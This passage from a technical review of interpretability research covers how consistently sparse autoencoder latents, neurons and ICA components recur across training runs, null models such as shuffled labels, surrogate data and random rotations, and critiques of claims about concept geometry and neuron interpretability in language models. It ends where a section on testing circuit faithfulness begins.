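Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They matched the encoder weights and the decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this strict rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

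The overlap fell as the dictionary size or the number of active latents increased, and rose with longer training. Older ReLU SAEs, trained with an $L_1$ penalty, agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies reported over 90% agreement on GPT-2, but for smaller ReLU SAEs.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell as more SAEs were compared, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some latents would never recur, though nine runs are few for such an extrapolation.

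A larger experiment used 96 seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a latent at cosine} \ge 0.7}{95}$$

They called a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% unstable, with relatively few near the middle. The type of SAE made a large difference:

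| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with $L_1$ penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several levels of sparsity. In this table, the SAE types that reconstruct activations better have fewer stable latents, so choosing among them by explained variance alone would favour the least reproducible ones. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

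The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Descriptions of the unstable latents more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. The unstable latents also mattered less for reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four of them for every stable one, to allow for the difference in frequency, and the unstable ones still had much less effect on explained variance.

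In SAEs on the small model Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found that a smaller share of latents recurred across seeds when more were active at a time. With three seeds, 64% of latents recurred in every run when 64 were active, 56% when 128 were active, and only 3.4% when 256 were active. In the last case 69% of the latents were never active, but even among the rest only about 16% recurred.

All three studies gave every SAE the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues warn that this probably makes latents easier to match, so fully independent runs may produce lower figures.

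### Why the reported figures differ

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should routinely report how well independent runs agree, and that SAEs can agree much more than the skeptics suggest. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had a mean correlation of 0.80 between runs.

This doesn't contradict the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found for the same language model. A pair with a cosine of 0.6 contributes to a mean correlation but isn't included in a count of pairs above 0.7. Song and colleagues also compared only the decoder directions, used half as many latents, took the activations from a different place in the network, and chose each SAE's settings to give the highest agreement. New runs with the chosen settings would give a fairer estimate.

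The cosines also vary widely around this average. Latents active between 0.1 and 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequently active ones. The cosines seem to reflect similarity in meaning. When a language model rated how similar the descriptions of two matched latents were, pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, while pairs below about 0.11 averaged 1.7.

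The studies disagree about which type of SAE is most consistent across seeds. Song and colleagues found the highest agreement for TopK and BatchTopK, and attributed the lower agreement of ReLU SAEs to their many rarely active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose found the opposite order. The ranking probably depends on training settings as well as SAE type.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports much lower figures. It counts two latents as matched if each is the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. In SAEs trained on pruned and unpruned versions of Gemma 3 and Llama, only 1.1% to 3.9% of latents matched. The matching rule is about as strict as one-to-one assignment (both give one match in the three-latent example), so the choice of measure is unlikely to explain why the result is ten times lower than Paulo and Belrose's. How the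 SAEs were trained probably matters more.

Part of Song and colleagues' optimism comes from a theorem. Suppose every activation vector is an exact sum of $k$ directions from a dictionary of $M$, and no two different combinations of $k$ directions give the same sum. Then a suitable set of

$$k\binom{M}{k}^2$$

examples is enough to determine the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its directions. For 16,384 latents with only three active, this number is already about $10^{24}$. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since a TopK SAE recovered 16 artificial features almost perfectly (a mean correlation of 0.97) from 50,000 examples, while the formula gives 940,800. But real SAEs do not reconstruct activations exactly, so the theorem cannot guarantee that they will agree.

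Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations, not a list of the features the network uses. Song and colleagues reply that explanations built on latents are hard to check or reuse if the latents change with every run. Which view is right depends on what is being claimed about a latent. If switching off one latent reliably removes an unwanted behaviour, the latent is useful even if no other SAE contains it. But if the claim is that the network itself represents a concept by one particular direction, other runs should find that direction too.

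### More data and more active latents

Seed studies leave open whether SAEs disagree because they have seen too little data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to that of the reference. The latents themselves took much longer to agree, as the results for Gemma-2-2B show:

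| SAE and training tokens | Encoder and decoder give the same partner | Same partner and both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK, 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK, 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU, 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU, 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU, 50 million | 85% | 47% |

An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well long before its latents settle. The paper also proves that two SAEs will learn the same latents if they have enough data, training finds the best dictionary, and only one dictionary is best, apart from the order of its latents. If several dictionaries are equally good, more data will not make the runs learn the same one.

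The middle column of the table is weak evidence of shared features. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the matched latents have the same number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). This would be very unlikely with independent seeds, so the SAEs probably had the same starting weights. The two versions of latent 2782 have a cosine below 0.2 and different descriptions, one about the word "average" and the other about mathematical formatting. They may match only because they started from the same direction. If so, the figures in both columns could be lower for SAEs with different seeds.

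A latent also needs to be reliable within one SAE. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. Rare latents in TopK SAEs on GPT-2 stayed active 65% of the time with 32 active latents and 50% with 128, even though reconstruction improved. Dictionary size made little difference.

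A larger $k$ makes rare latents less reliable because the values around the TopK cutoff are closer together, so a small change in wording can push a latent below the cutoff. Active latents nearest the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6%. Some dropouts are correct, because a latent for a particular word should stop being active when that word is gone. Huang and colleagues did not compare seeds, but the closer spacing of values around the cutoff might also help explain why runs with a larger $k$ agree less.

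### Neurons shared across GPT-2 models

Directions in two separately trained networks are not comparable because each network has its own coordinates, so researchers run both networks on the same text and correlate the activity of their parts. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) did this with neurons in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed. Using neurons avoids the problem of an adaptive decomposition, since they are fixed once the network is trained.

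Gurnee and colleagues allowed for chance matches by subtracting a baseline in which random mixtures of neurons replaced the neurons of each layer in the other model:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation of neuron $i$ with neuron $j$ in model $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{ij}^{(m)}$ is its correlation with random mixture $j$. A neuron counted as universal if this excess was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) qualified, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. For example, one was active almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma, and another was active in medical texts.

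Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small models through training. The share of neurons that were universal grew from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000, and over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints. The share depends heavily on the threshold. At 300,000 steps, it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6.

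Nandan and colleagues also report that setting the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, while setting all the others to zero changed them very little. The second result is hard to believe, since the others make up about 94% of the neurons. It needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that the predictions depend mostly on the universal neurons.

If features lie along directions that combine many neurons, two networks could represent the same features without having any neurons in common. A low share of universal neurons therefore does not mean that the networks learned different things. Bricken and colleagues found one feature that recurred in decompositions of two small transformers, where they matched latents for Arabic script.

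### Repeated runs in independent component analysis

Users of ICA have dealt with unstable components for much longer. A common tool, ICASSO, runs the algorithm many times from random starting points, often on resampled data, and groups similar components into clusters. Artoni, Menicucci and colleagues (2014), in *RELICA*, applied this approach to recordings of electrical activity from 71 electrodes on the scalp. For each of 14 people they made 150 bootstrap samples, which are datasets of the original size drawn from the recording with replacement. They scored each cluster $C_m$ by

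$$Q_m = \frac{1}{|C_m|^2}\sum_{i,j \in C_m}\sigma_{ij} - \frac{1}{|C_m|\,|C_{-m}|}\sum_{i \in C_m}\sum_{j \in C_{-m}}\sigma_{ij}$$

where $\sigma_{ij}$ is the similarity of two components and $C_{-m}$ contains all the components outside the cluster. The score is the average similarity within the cluster minus the average similarity to everything else. It is close to 1 if nearly the same component appears in every run and resembles no other.

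Some of the most repeatable components came from line noise, the interference from mains electricity. Artoni and colleagues therefore added a second test, which checks whether a component's pattern across the scalp could come from a single small source in the brain. *RELICA* recommends relying on a component only if it does well on both tests.

Another approach splits the data in half and compares the results. *Measuring auditory cortical responses in Tursiops truncatus*, a study of bottlenose dolphins, notes that there is no objective criterion for the reliability of an ICA solution. It proposes checking whether two halves of the brain recordings agree more closely with each other than with recordings of the heart. If they do not, the agreement probably comes from the method.

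Splitting can also help choose how many components to extract. *The human vestibular cortex* divided its participants into random halves 50 times, ran ICA with 1 to 60 components on each half, and kept the number of components that gave the best agreement between halves. Agreement measured on the same data used to make the choice will be somewhat too high, as with the SAE settings that Song and colleagues selected.

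None of the SAE studies above trained separate SAEs on two halves of the text. Doing so, with a different seed for each half, would test the combined effect of changing the starting weights and the data. Splitting by document would be safer than splitting by token, because tokens from one document are related.

### Stable components that are artefacts

Latents in different SAEs can match merely because the SAEs started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, that every SAE in it began from the same seed. They suggest that this may account for some of the matches that other researchers found between SAEs on neighbouring layers. Korznikov and colleagues found that the directions of latents barely change early in training, which makes this explanation more plausible.

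The method can also impose a repeatable pattern on fresh data, as empirical mode decomposition does with its doubling periods in white noise.

The text is harder to rule out as a source of agreement between seeds, because every SAE in a seed study is trained on activations from the same text. The most direct check is to repeat the study on a random network. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this with a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply over a wide range of matching thresholds, while auto-interpretability scores could still be high. In this experiment, stability distinguished the trained network from the random one, which auto-interpretability scores might not have done.

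Dictionary size may explain part of the difference. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, but the SAEs had only 16,384 latents. If the random network's latents mostly detect single tokens, they can't cover the whole vocabulary, and each run could cover a different subset. A larger dictionary might then make the random network's latents more stable. Anyone using stability to tell the two networks apart should therefore try several dictionary sizes.

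### Real features that do not recur

Suppose a network has 1,000 equally common features and each SAE has room to learn only 100 of them, chosen at random. Every latent matches a real feature, yet two runs will share only about 10% of their latents. The chance that a given latent appears in none of eight other runs is $0.9^8$, or 43%. With 95 other runs, that chance is almost zero, so training many SAEs can reveal features that any one of them would probably miss.

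Under this simple model, every latent would recur in about a tenth of the runs, but most of the GPT-2 latents recurred in nearly all runs or nearly none. Random omission of equally common features therefore describes those SAEs poorly as a whole. It could still apply to rare features, and a real feature that gets a latent in only 3% of runs would count as unstable.

Song and colleagues used artificial data to test SAEs with fewer latents than features and SAEs with more. With 80 latents for 800 features, the mean correlation was 0.75 with the true features but 0.60 between runs. With 160 latents for 80 features, it was 0.95 with the true features but 0.77 between runs, because the surplus latents differed from run to run. Agreement between runs therefore understated how well each SAE had recovered the features.

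A feature can also fail to reappear because it shares a small subspace with others. Gerasimov and colleagues built 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane had an average reappearance rate of only about 0.25. Every run found the plane, but the directions within it differed between runs because many sets of directions can describe the same points.

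Something similar may happen in GPT-2. The unstable latents of one SAE occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions of that subspace accounted well for the unstable latents of other SAEs. In such cases, testing whether the subspace recurs makes more sense than testing whether each latent does. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that a shared subspace may not explain every unstable latent.

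Some latents without a match are easy to interpret. One in Paulo and Belrose's experiment was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but the latent paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and a vague description about characters inside longer words. Neither the good score nor the missing match is enough to tell whether the network uses the feature.

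Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents of several SAEs, selected the most recurrent ones and built a new SAE from them. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. This is a sensible way to get a more reproducible dictionary for general use, but it is riskier when searching for a rare concept, because selecting by recurrence favours common features.

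## What do shuffled labels, shuffled data and rotated activations test?

A random network lacks everything that training put into the weights, but claims are often narrower than that. Someone may claim only that a latent responds to politeness, or that single neurons are meaningful units. Null models for these narrower claims keep the trained network and shuffle the labels, shuffle the data or rotate the activations.

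### Permuting the labels

Suppose a latent has activity 9, 8, 7 and 5 on four polite sentences and 6, 4, 3 and 2 on four rude ones. The polite average is 3.5 higher. If politeness were unrelated to the activity, every assignment of the labels would be equally likely. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight sentences to call polite. Only the actual labels and the assignment that swaps the labels of the 5 and the 6 give a difference of at least 3.5, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. With 1,000 sentences there are too many assignments to list, so the researcher shuffles the labels a few thousand times and counts how often the difference is at least as large as with the actual labels.

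This permutation test doesn't assume anything about how the activity is distributed, but it does assume that the labels are interchangeable. If the four polite sentences all came from one letter and the four rude ones from another, the latent might be responding to the subject of the first letter rather than to politeness. The labels should then be shuffled between whole letters instead of individual sentences. For this purpose the eight sentences count as only two examples, which allow only two assignments of the labels, so the p-value can't be below 0.5.

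A small p-value shows that the activity is related to the labels, and nothing about where the relation came from. Probes on random BERT models classify sentiment well above chance, so they should pass a permutation test too. (The shuffled labels in the saliency experiments tested something different, because Adebayo and colleagues retrained the network on them.)

### Surrogate data

Many claims are about a pattern in the data and involve no labels. The equivalent of shuffling is then to generate surrogate data, which share some simple statistics with the real data and are otherwise random. James Theiler and colleagues made the approach popular in 1992 with *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*. Their best-known method, phase randomisation, takes the Fourier transform of a signal, keeps the size of each coefficient and replaces its phase with a random one:

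$$c_k = |c_k|\,e^{i\phi_k} \quad\longrightarrow\quad c'_k = |c_k|\,e^{i\theta_k}$$

The angles $\theta_k$ are uniform between 0 and $2\pi$, with $\theta_{N-k} = -\theta_k$ so that the new signal is real. The surrogate has the same spectrum as the original, and hence the same autocorrelation, but it loses any structure that depends on how the waves line up.

If a sawtooth signal rises by 1 for nine steps and then drops by 9, the average cube of its step-to-step change is (9 − 729)/10, or −72. The negative sign reflects the sudden drops. The same quantity averages zero across phase-randomised surrogates, where sudden rises are as likely as sudden drops, so the spectrum can't explain the asymmetry. The test doesn't identify the cause, however. A recording that simply becomes noisier halfway through can also differ from its surrogates, because they spread the noise evenly throughout.

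Brain recordings need a more elaborate control. A typical dataset contains firing rates by time, neuron and experimental condition. The rates change smoothly over time, many neurons behave alike, and similar conditions produce similar responses. Any of these could make a plot of the whole population look organised, much as a random walk produces neat curves under principal component analysis. Shuffling the times or conditions separately for each neuron would also destroy the correlations between neurons, so almost any pattern would look significant.

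Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham addressed this in *Structure in neural population recordings* (2017). Their surrogates keep the means and the three sets of covariances. The covariance across neurons, for example, is

$$\Sigma_{\text{neurons}} = \sum_{t,c} \mathbf{x}_{tc}\,\mathbf{x}_{tc}^{\mathsf T}$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{tc}$ lists every neuron's rate at time $t$ in condition $c$, after subtracting the means. They then draw new tables from the most random distribution (the one with maximum entropy) that has these means and covariances on average. One of their cases was a claim that activity in monkeys' motor cortex follows a common rotating pattern during reaches. The real recordings fitted such a pattern better than the surrogates did, so smoothness and correlation were not enough to explain it.

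Matching the right statistic can also reverse a comparison between two systems. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, study a method that divides the information two sources give about a target into parts. Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. In one example, the target is half the sum of two correlated sources, plus noise, and only the noise level changes. By their formulas, synergy makes up 56% of the total information at the lowest noise level and 26% at the highest, although the relation between sources and target is the same. Dividing by the total doesn't remove this effect of noise, since these figures are already shares of the total.

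Liardi and colleagues generate many random systems with the same total information as the real one, decompose each of them, and report where the real system falls among them. A synergy at the 90th percentile is higher than in about 90% of those random systems. Any score for a neural network that depends on an uninteresting quantity, such as the scale of the activations, should likewise be compared with scores from random systems that match the network on that quantity.

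### The geometry of hierarchical concepts

A prominent claim about language models shows how much the choice of simple statistics matters. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, asked how a model represents concepts such as "animal" and "mammal". They worked with the last step of the model, which turns a context into probabilities for the next token:

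$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(\lambda(x)^{\mathsf T}\gamma(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\left(\lambda(x)^{\mathsf T}\gamma(y')\right)}$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is the activation vector for the context and $\gamma(y)$ is a learned vector for token $y$, called its unembedding. Before comparing the unembeddings, they whitened them, which means subtracting the average and rescaling so that the variance is 1 in every direction:

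$$\mathbf{g}(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\left(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\right)$$

They then used a form of discriminant analysis to find a vector $\boldsymbol{\ell}_w$ for each category $w$ from the words that belong to it. Park and colleagues did this in Google's Gemma model for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. They reported that the vector for a category is at right angles to the step from that category to a subcategory, so that

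$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}} \perp \left(\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{mammal}} - \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}\right)$$

They also found that the vectors for alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish form a simplex, which is a triangle, a tetrahedron or their equivalent in more dimensions. Combinations of such categories form larger polytopes, or many-sided solids. The paper won an award at a 2024 interpretability workshop and was selected for an oral presentation at ICLR 2025.

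In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) reran the published code on categories that should not have this geometry. One set grouped emotion words under headings such as joy and sadness. Another had five nonsense categories, each containing around 100 unrelated objects. They also tested the original animal categories with random vectors in place of the trained unembeddings. Orthogonality and simplices appeared in all three tests. Joy and sadness were orthogonal, although Golechha and colleagues expected them to point in opposite directions.

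### Why nonsense categories pass

Much of the orthogonality follows from how the vectors are built. The discriminant analysis looks for a vector on which all the words of a category have about the same projection. Suppose it succeeds exactly, so that every animal word has projection $\|\boldsymbol{\ell}_w\|^2$ on the animal vector $\boldsymbol{\ell}_w$. Mammal words are animal words, so any average of them has this projection too. If the mammal vector $\boldsymbol{\ell}_z$ is such an average, then

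$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_w \cdot (\boldsymbol{\ell}_z - \boldsymbol{\ell}_w) = \|\boldsymbol{\ell}_w\|^2 - \|\boldsymbol{\ell}_w\|^2 = 0$$

The argument here uses only one fact about mammals, that their words are on the list of animal words. A suitable $\boldsymbol{\ell}_w$ exists for almost any list of fewer than 2,048 words, because each word adds one equation and $\boldsymbol{\ell}_w$ has 2,048 unknown coordinates. ICA constructs spikes from noise in much the same way.

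Golechha and colleagues give a toy example with six tokens whose whitened vectors are perpendicular. Call tokens a, b and c "bleggs", and call a on its own a "lant". With vectors of length 1, the blegg vector is $(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{c})/3$ and the lant vector is $\mathbf{a}$. The product of the blegg vector with the difference is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, as required, for categories that mean nothing. (Their own version adds the three vectors without dividing by 3. The product is then −2, so the argument needs the average.)

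Whitening accounts for the right angles between unrelated categories. It forces the covariance of the $k$ word vectors in $n$ dimensions to be the identity matrix, which fixes the sum of all their squared inner products at $k^2 n$. If the vectors have roughly equal lengths, each squared length is about $n$, and the average squared cosine over all pairs is

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{(\mathbf{g}_i \cdot \mathbf{g}_j)^2}{n^2} \approx \frac{1}{n}$$

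After whitening, a typical cosine in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions is about 0.02, whether the unembeddings are trained or random. So near-orthogonality after whitening is not evidence of learning, as Golechha and colleagues concluded.

The simplices are even weaker evidence, because practically any data would produce them, and no null model is needed to show this. Four points form a tetrahedron unless one lies in the plane of the other three, which practically never happens in 2,048 dimensions. A similar argument applies to larger solids. Golechha and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi which implies that a random point would fall inside the solid formed by the others only if there were an astronomical number of categories.

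The criticism also has weak points. Opposites such as "joy" and "sadness" appear in similar sentences, so it isn't obvious that their vectors should point in opposite directions. A commenter on a related post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language*, worried that words chosen by ChatGPT might not be random enough, and repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. The test with random unembeddings avoids this problem because random vectors carry no meaning, whichever words are chosen.

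Park and colleagues' slides for ICLR 2025 include their own comparison with shuffled vector representations. If a shuffle gives each word another word's vector, the mammals are still a subset of the animals, so the orthogonality above should survive. Any similarity between categories that have no words in common, such as birds and fish, should disappear. Held-out words would also be informative, because a direction fitted to half of the animal words should pick out the other half, while a direction fitted to half of a nonsense category should not. The average cosine of 0.02 is compatible with such effects, since related words make up a tiny share of all pairs.

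Even a real effect of this kind might have a simple source. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the hierarchical geometry to which words tend to occur together. To test this with a counterpart of Elsayed and Cunningham's method, one could build surrogate word vectors from co-occurrence counts alone and check whether the language model's vectors have any structure that the surrogates lack. Random unembeddings can't test this because they contain no information about the words.

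The same issue affects the geometry of SAE latents. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that latents which tend to be active together also lie close together, far more than they would if the directions were random. They also found that the variances of the cloud of directions along its principal components follow a power law, which is steepest in the middle layers. Both results rule out a shapeless cloud. But latents fitted to the same kind of text may lie close together because the activations on that text share a few strong directions, and a random walk also produces power-law variances. An SAE trained on surrogate activations with the same covariance would be a stricter comparison.

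### Rotating the activations

Claims about individual neurons need a different null model, because none of the methods above treats one neuron's axis differently from any other direction. A rotation does. Multiply every activation vector by a random matrix $R$ with $R^{\mathsf T}R = I$, and the distance between any two vectors stays the same:

$$\|R\mathbf{x} - R\mathbf{y}\|^2 = (\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y})^{\mathsf T} R^{\mathsf T} R\,(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}) = \|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}\|^2$$

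A random rotation also preserves all angles, but it makes each axis a random mixture of all the old neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations among the null models that are easy to build for a neural network.

Rotating the activations is useless for testing a probe or an SAE, because a linear probe can reach the same accuracy with rotated weights, and an SAE can reach the same loss with a rotated encoder and decoder. A score that hardly changes only confirms that the method doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Rotation is useful for testing the claim that neurons are the natural units of a network. If they are, they should be easier to interpret than the axes of the rotated activations.

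Early studies of image networks disagreed about this. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that single neurons were no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts. David Bau and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Network Dissection* (2017), with a more systematic measure. They used images in which people had labelled every pixel with objects, parts, materials and colours. For each neuron they marked the region $M$ where its activity was in its top 0.5%, and compared it with the region $L$ covered by each concept:

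$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

A neuron counted as a detector if its best-matching concept scored above 0.04. With such a low threshold and over a thousand concepts to choose from, some matches are bound to be accidental. But Bau and colleagues ran the same search on the rotated axes, which matched far fewer distinct concepts, and the number fell gradually as the rotation increased. Chance matches therefore couldn't explain why that network's neurons matched more concepts than the rotated axes did.

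In the MLP, the part of each transformer layer that contains its neurons, a nonlinear function acts on every neuron separately. This can make activations sparser along neurons than along rotated axes, even in a network that has learned nothing. Suppose a random layer receives normally distributed inputs and applies a ReLU. Half of its neurons are at zero, and the most active 7.8% account for about 57% of the total squared activation. After a random rotation, the values are roughly normal, none is exactly zero, and the strongest 7.8% account for about 38%. To show that training made the neurons special, one has to compare the gap between neurons and rotated axes in the trained network with the same gap in a random one.

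### Are neurons the right units after all?

These comparisons matter again because several groups argued in 2026 that neurons are much easier to interpret than most researchers had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata (2026) estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main role, and about 7% have two related roles.

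Cammarata compares this with earlier audits and older architectures. Bricken and colleagues had scored the median neuron of their one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a 2023 project at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. In the image network InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after architectural improvements, with the same size and training data. The InceptionV1 comparison is a good one because so little else changed. The language model comparison is looser because the models, the tools and the standard for "one job" all changed at once. Cammarata also says that the figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and on what counts as a single thing. Judging random directions by the same rules would show how easily a direction can pass them.

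The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons could be used to tell passages that activated them from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a removed neuron with a simulation based on its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

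Comparing against random text is an easy test, because a description such as "sports" will exclude most of it even if the neuron responds only to cricket. The repair figure is a harder test because it depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output. Tigges and colleagues also include random-direction baselines when they analyze what neurons do within circuits. These baselines are the right kind of control for a claim that each neuron has only a few roles.

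*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares MLP neurons with SAEs and finds that the neurons are an equally sparse basis. This helps anyone choosing between the two, because neurons need no extra training and don't change with an SAE's seed. But SAEs also score well on random networks, so matching an SAE doesn't show that either neurons or SAE features are the network's own units.

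*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, defines a neuron's meaning by what it adds to the model's activations instead of what makes it active. A neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed vector, which Shone and Dunlap translate into words with the J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed this tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to identify the concepts a model is ready to put into words. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two unrelated subjects, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds "John" in both cases.

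Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This low rate alone doesn't distinguish clean neurons from unreadable ones, because a random vector might show no clear concept and would then rarely show two. Their interventions are better evidence. They switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

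*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* compares neurons with practical alternatives. The selected neurons were generally better at spotting harmful text than searches for keywords or similar passages, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still. For steering the model's behaviour, neurons were roughly as effective as trained methods. These baselines measure usefulness, but a direction can be useful without being one of the network's natural units, as a good probe shows.

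*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the Goodfire results. It measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. As models grow, the share they must keep falls, from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family, but the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire's figure of 7.8% also left out the shared expert, a subnetwork that processes every token. With the shared expert's neurons included, the model Goodfire tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if one ranks them all together.

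The same post adds a null model for the router. Neurons inside an expert look very selective because their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. But an expert only receives the tokens that the router sends it, and these may already be alike. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of using the router's groups. The neurons then looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens. The result may not carry over to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check there.

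## Do circuits and causal explanations also appear in random networks?

Causal explanations can appear in random networks if the method is flexible enough. In one experiment, interventions on language models with random weights almost perfectly matched an algorithm for a task the models could not perform. The better-documented problem with circuits is that many incompatible ones can explain the same trained network equally well.

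Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) show what information activations contain, but not whether the network uses it. Interventions are meant to test this by changing one part of the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. This rules out explanations based on parts that have no effect. But more than one explanation may still fit, and the mechanism may come from the method rather than the network.

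### Ablation and faithfulness

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a graph. Its nodes are MLP layers and attention heads (which move information between tokens), and its edges carry the output of one node to another. A circuit keeps only some of the edges.

To run a circuit on its own, one has to replace its missing inputs. Zero ablation sets them to zero, while patching uses their values from a run on a similar prompt that lacks the key information. For example, GPT-2 tends to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a year after 1973. To test a circuit for this behaviour, one can take the missing values from a run on the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973.

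Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit $C$ reproduces the behaviour of the model $M$:

$$F(M,C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|s(M(x),y) - s(C(x),y)\big|^k$$

Here $s$ scores the output on the task, $k$ is 1 or 2, and lower values are better. A low value shows that the circuit can perform the task under that kind of ablation, but the rest of the network may be able to perform it too.

### Tests on six circuits

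Shi and colleagues tested six circuits from earlier work. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models:

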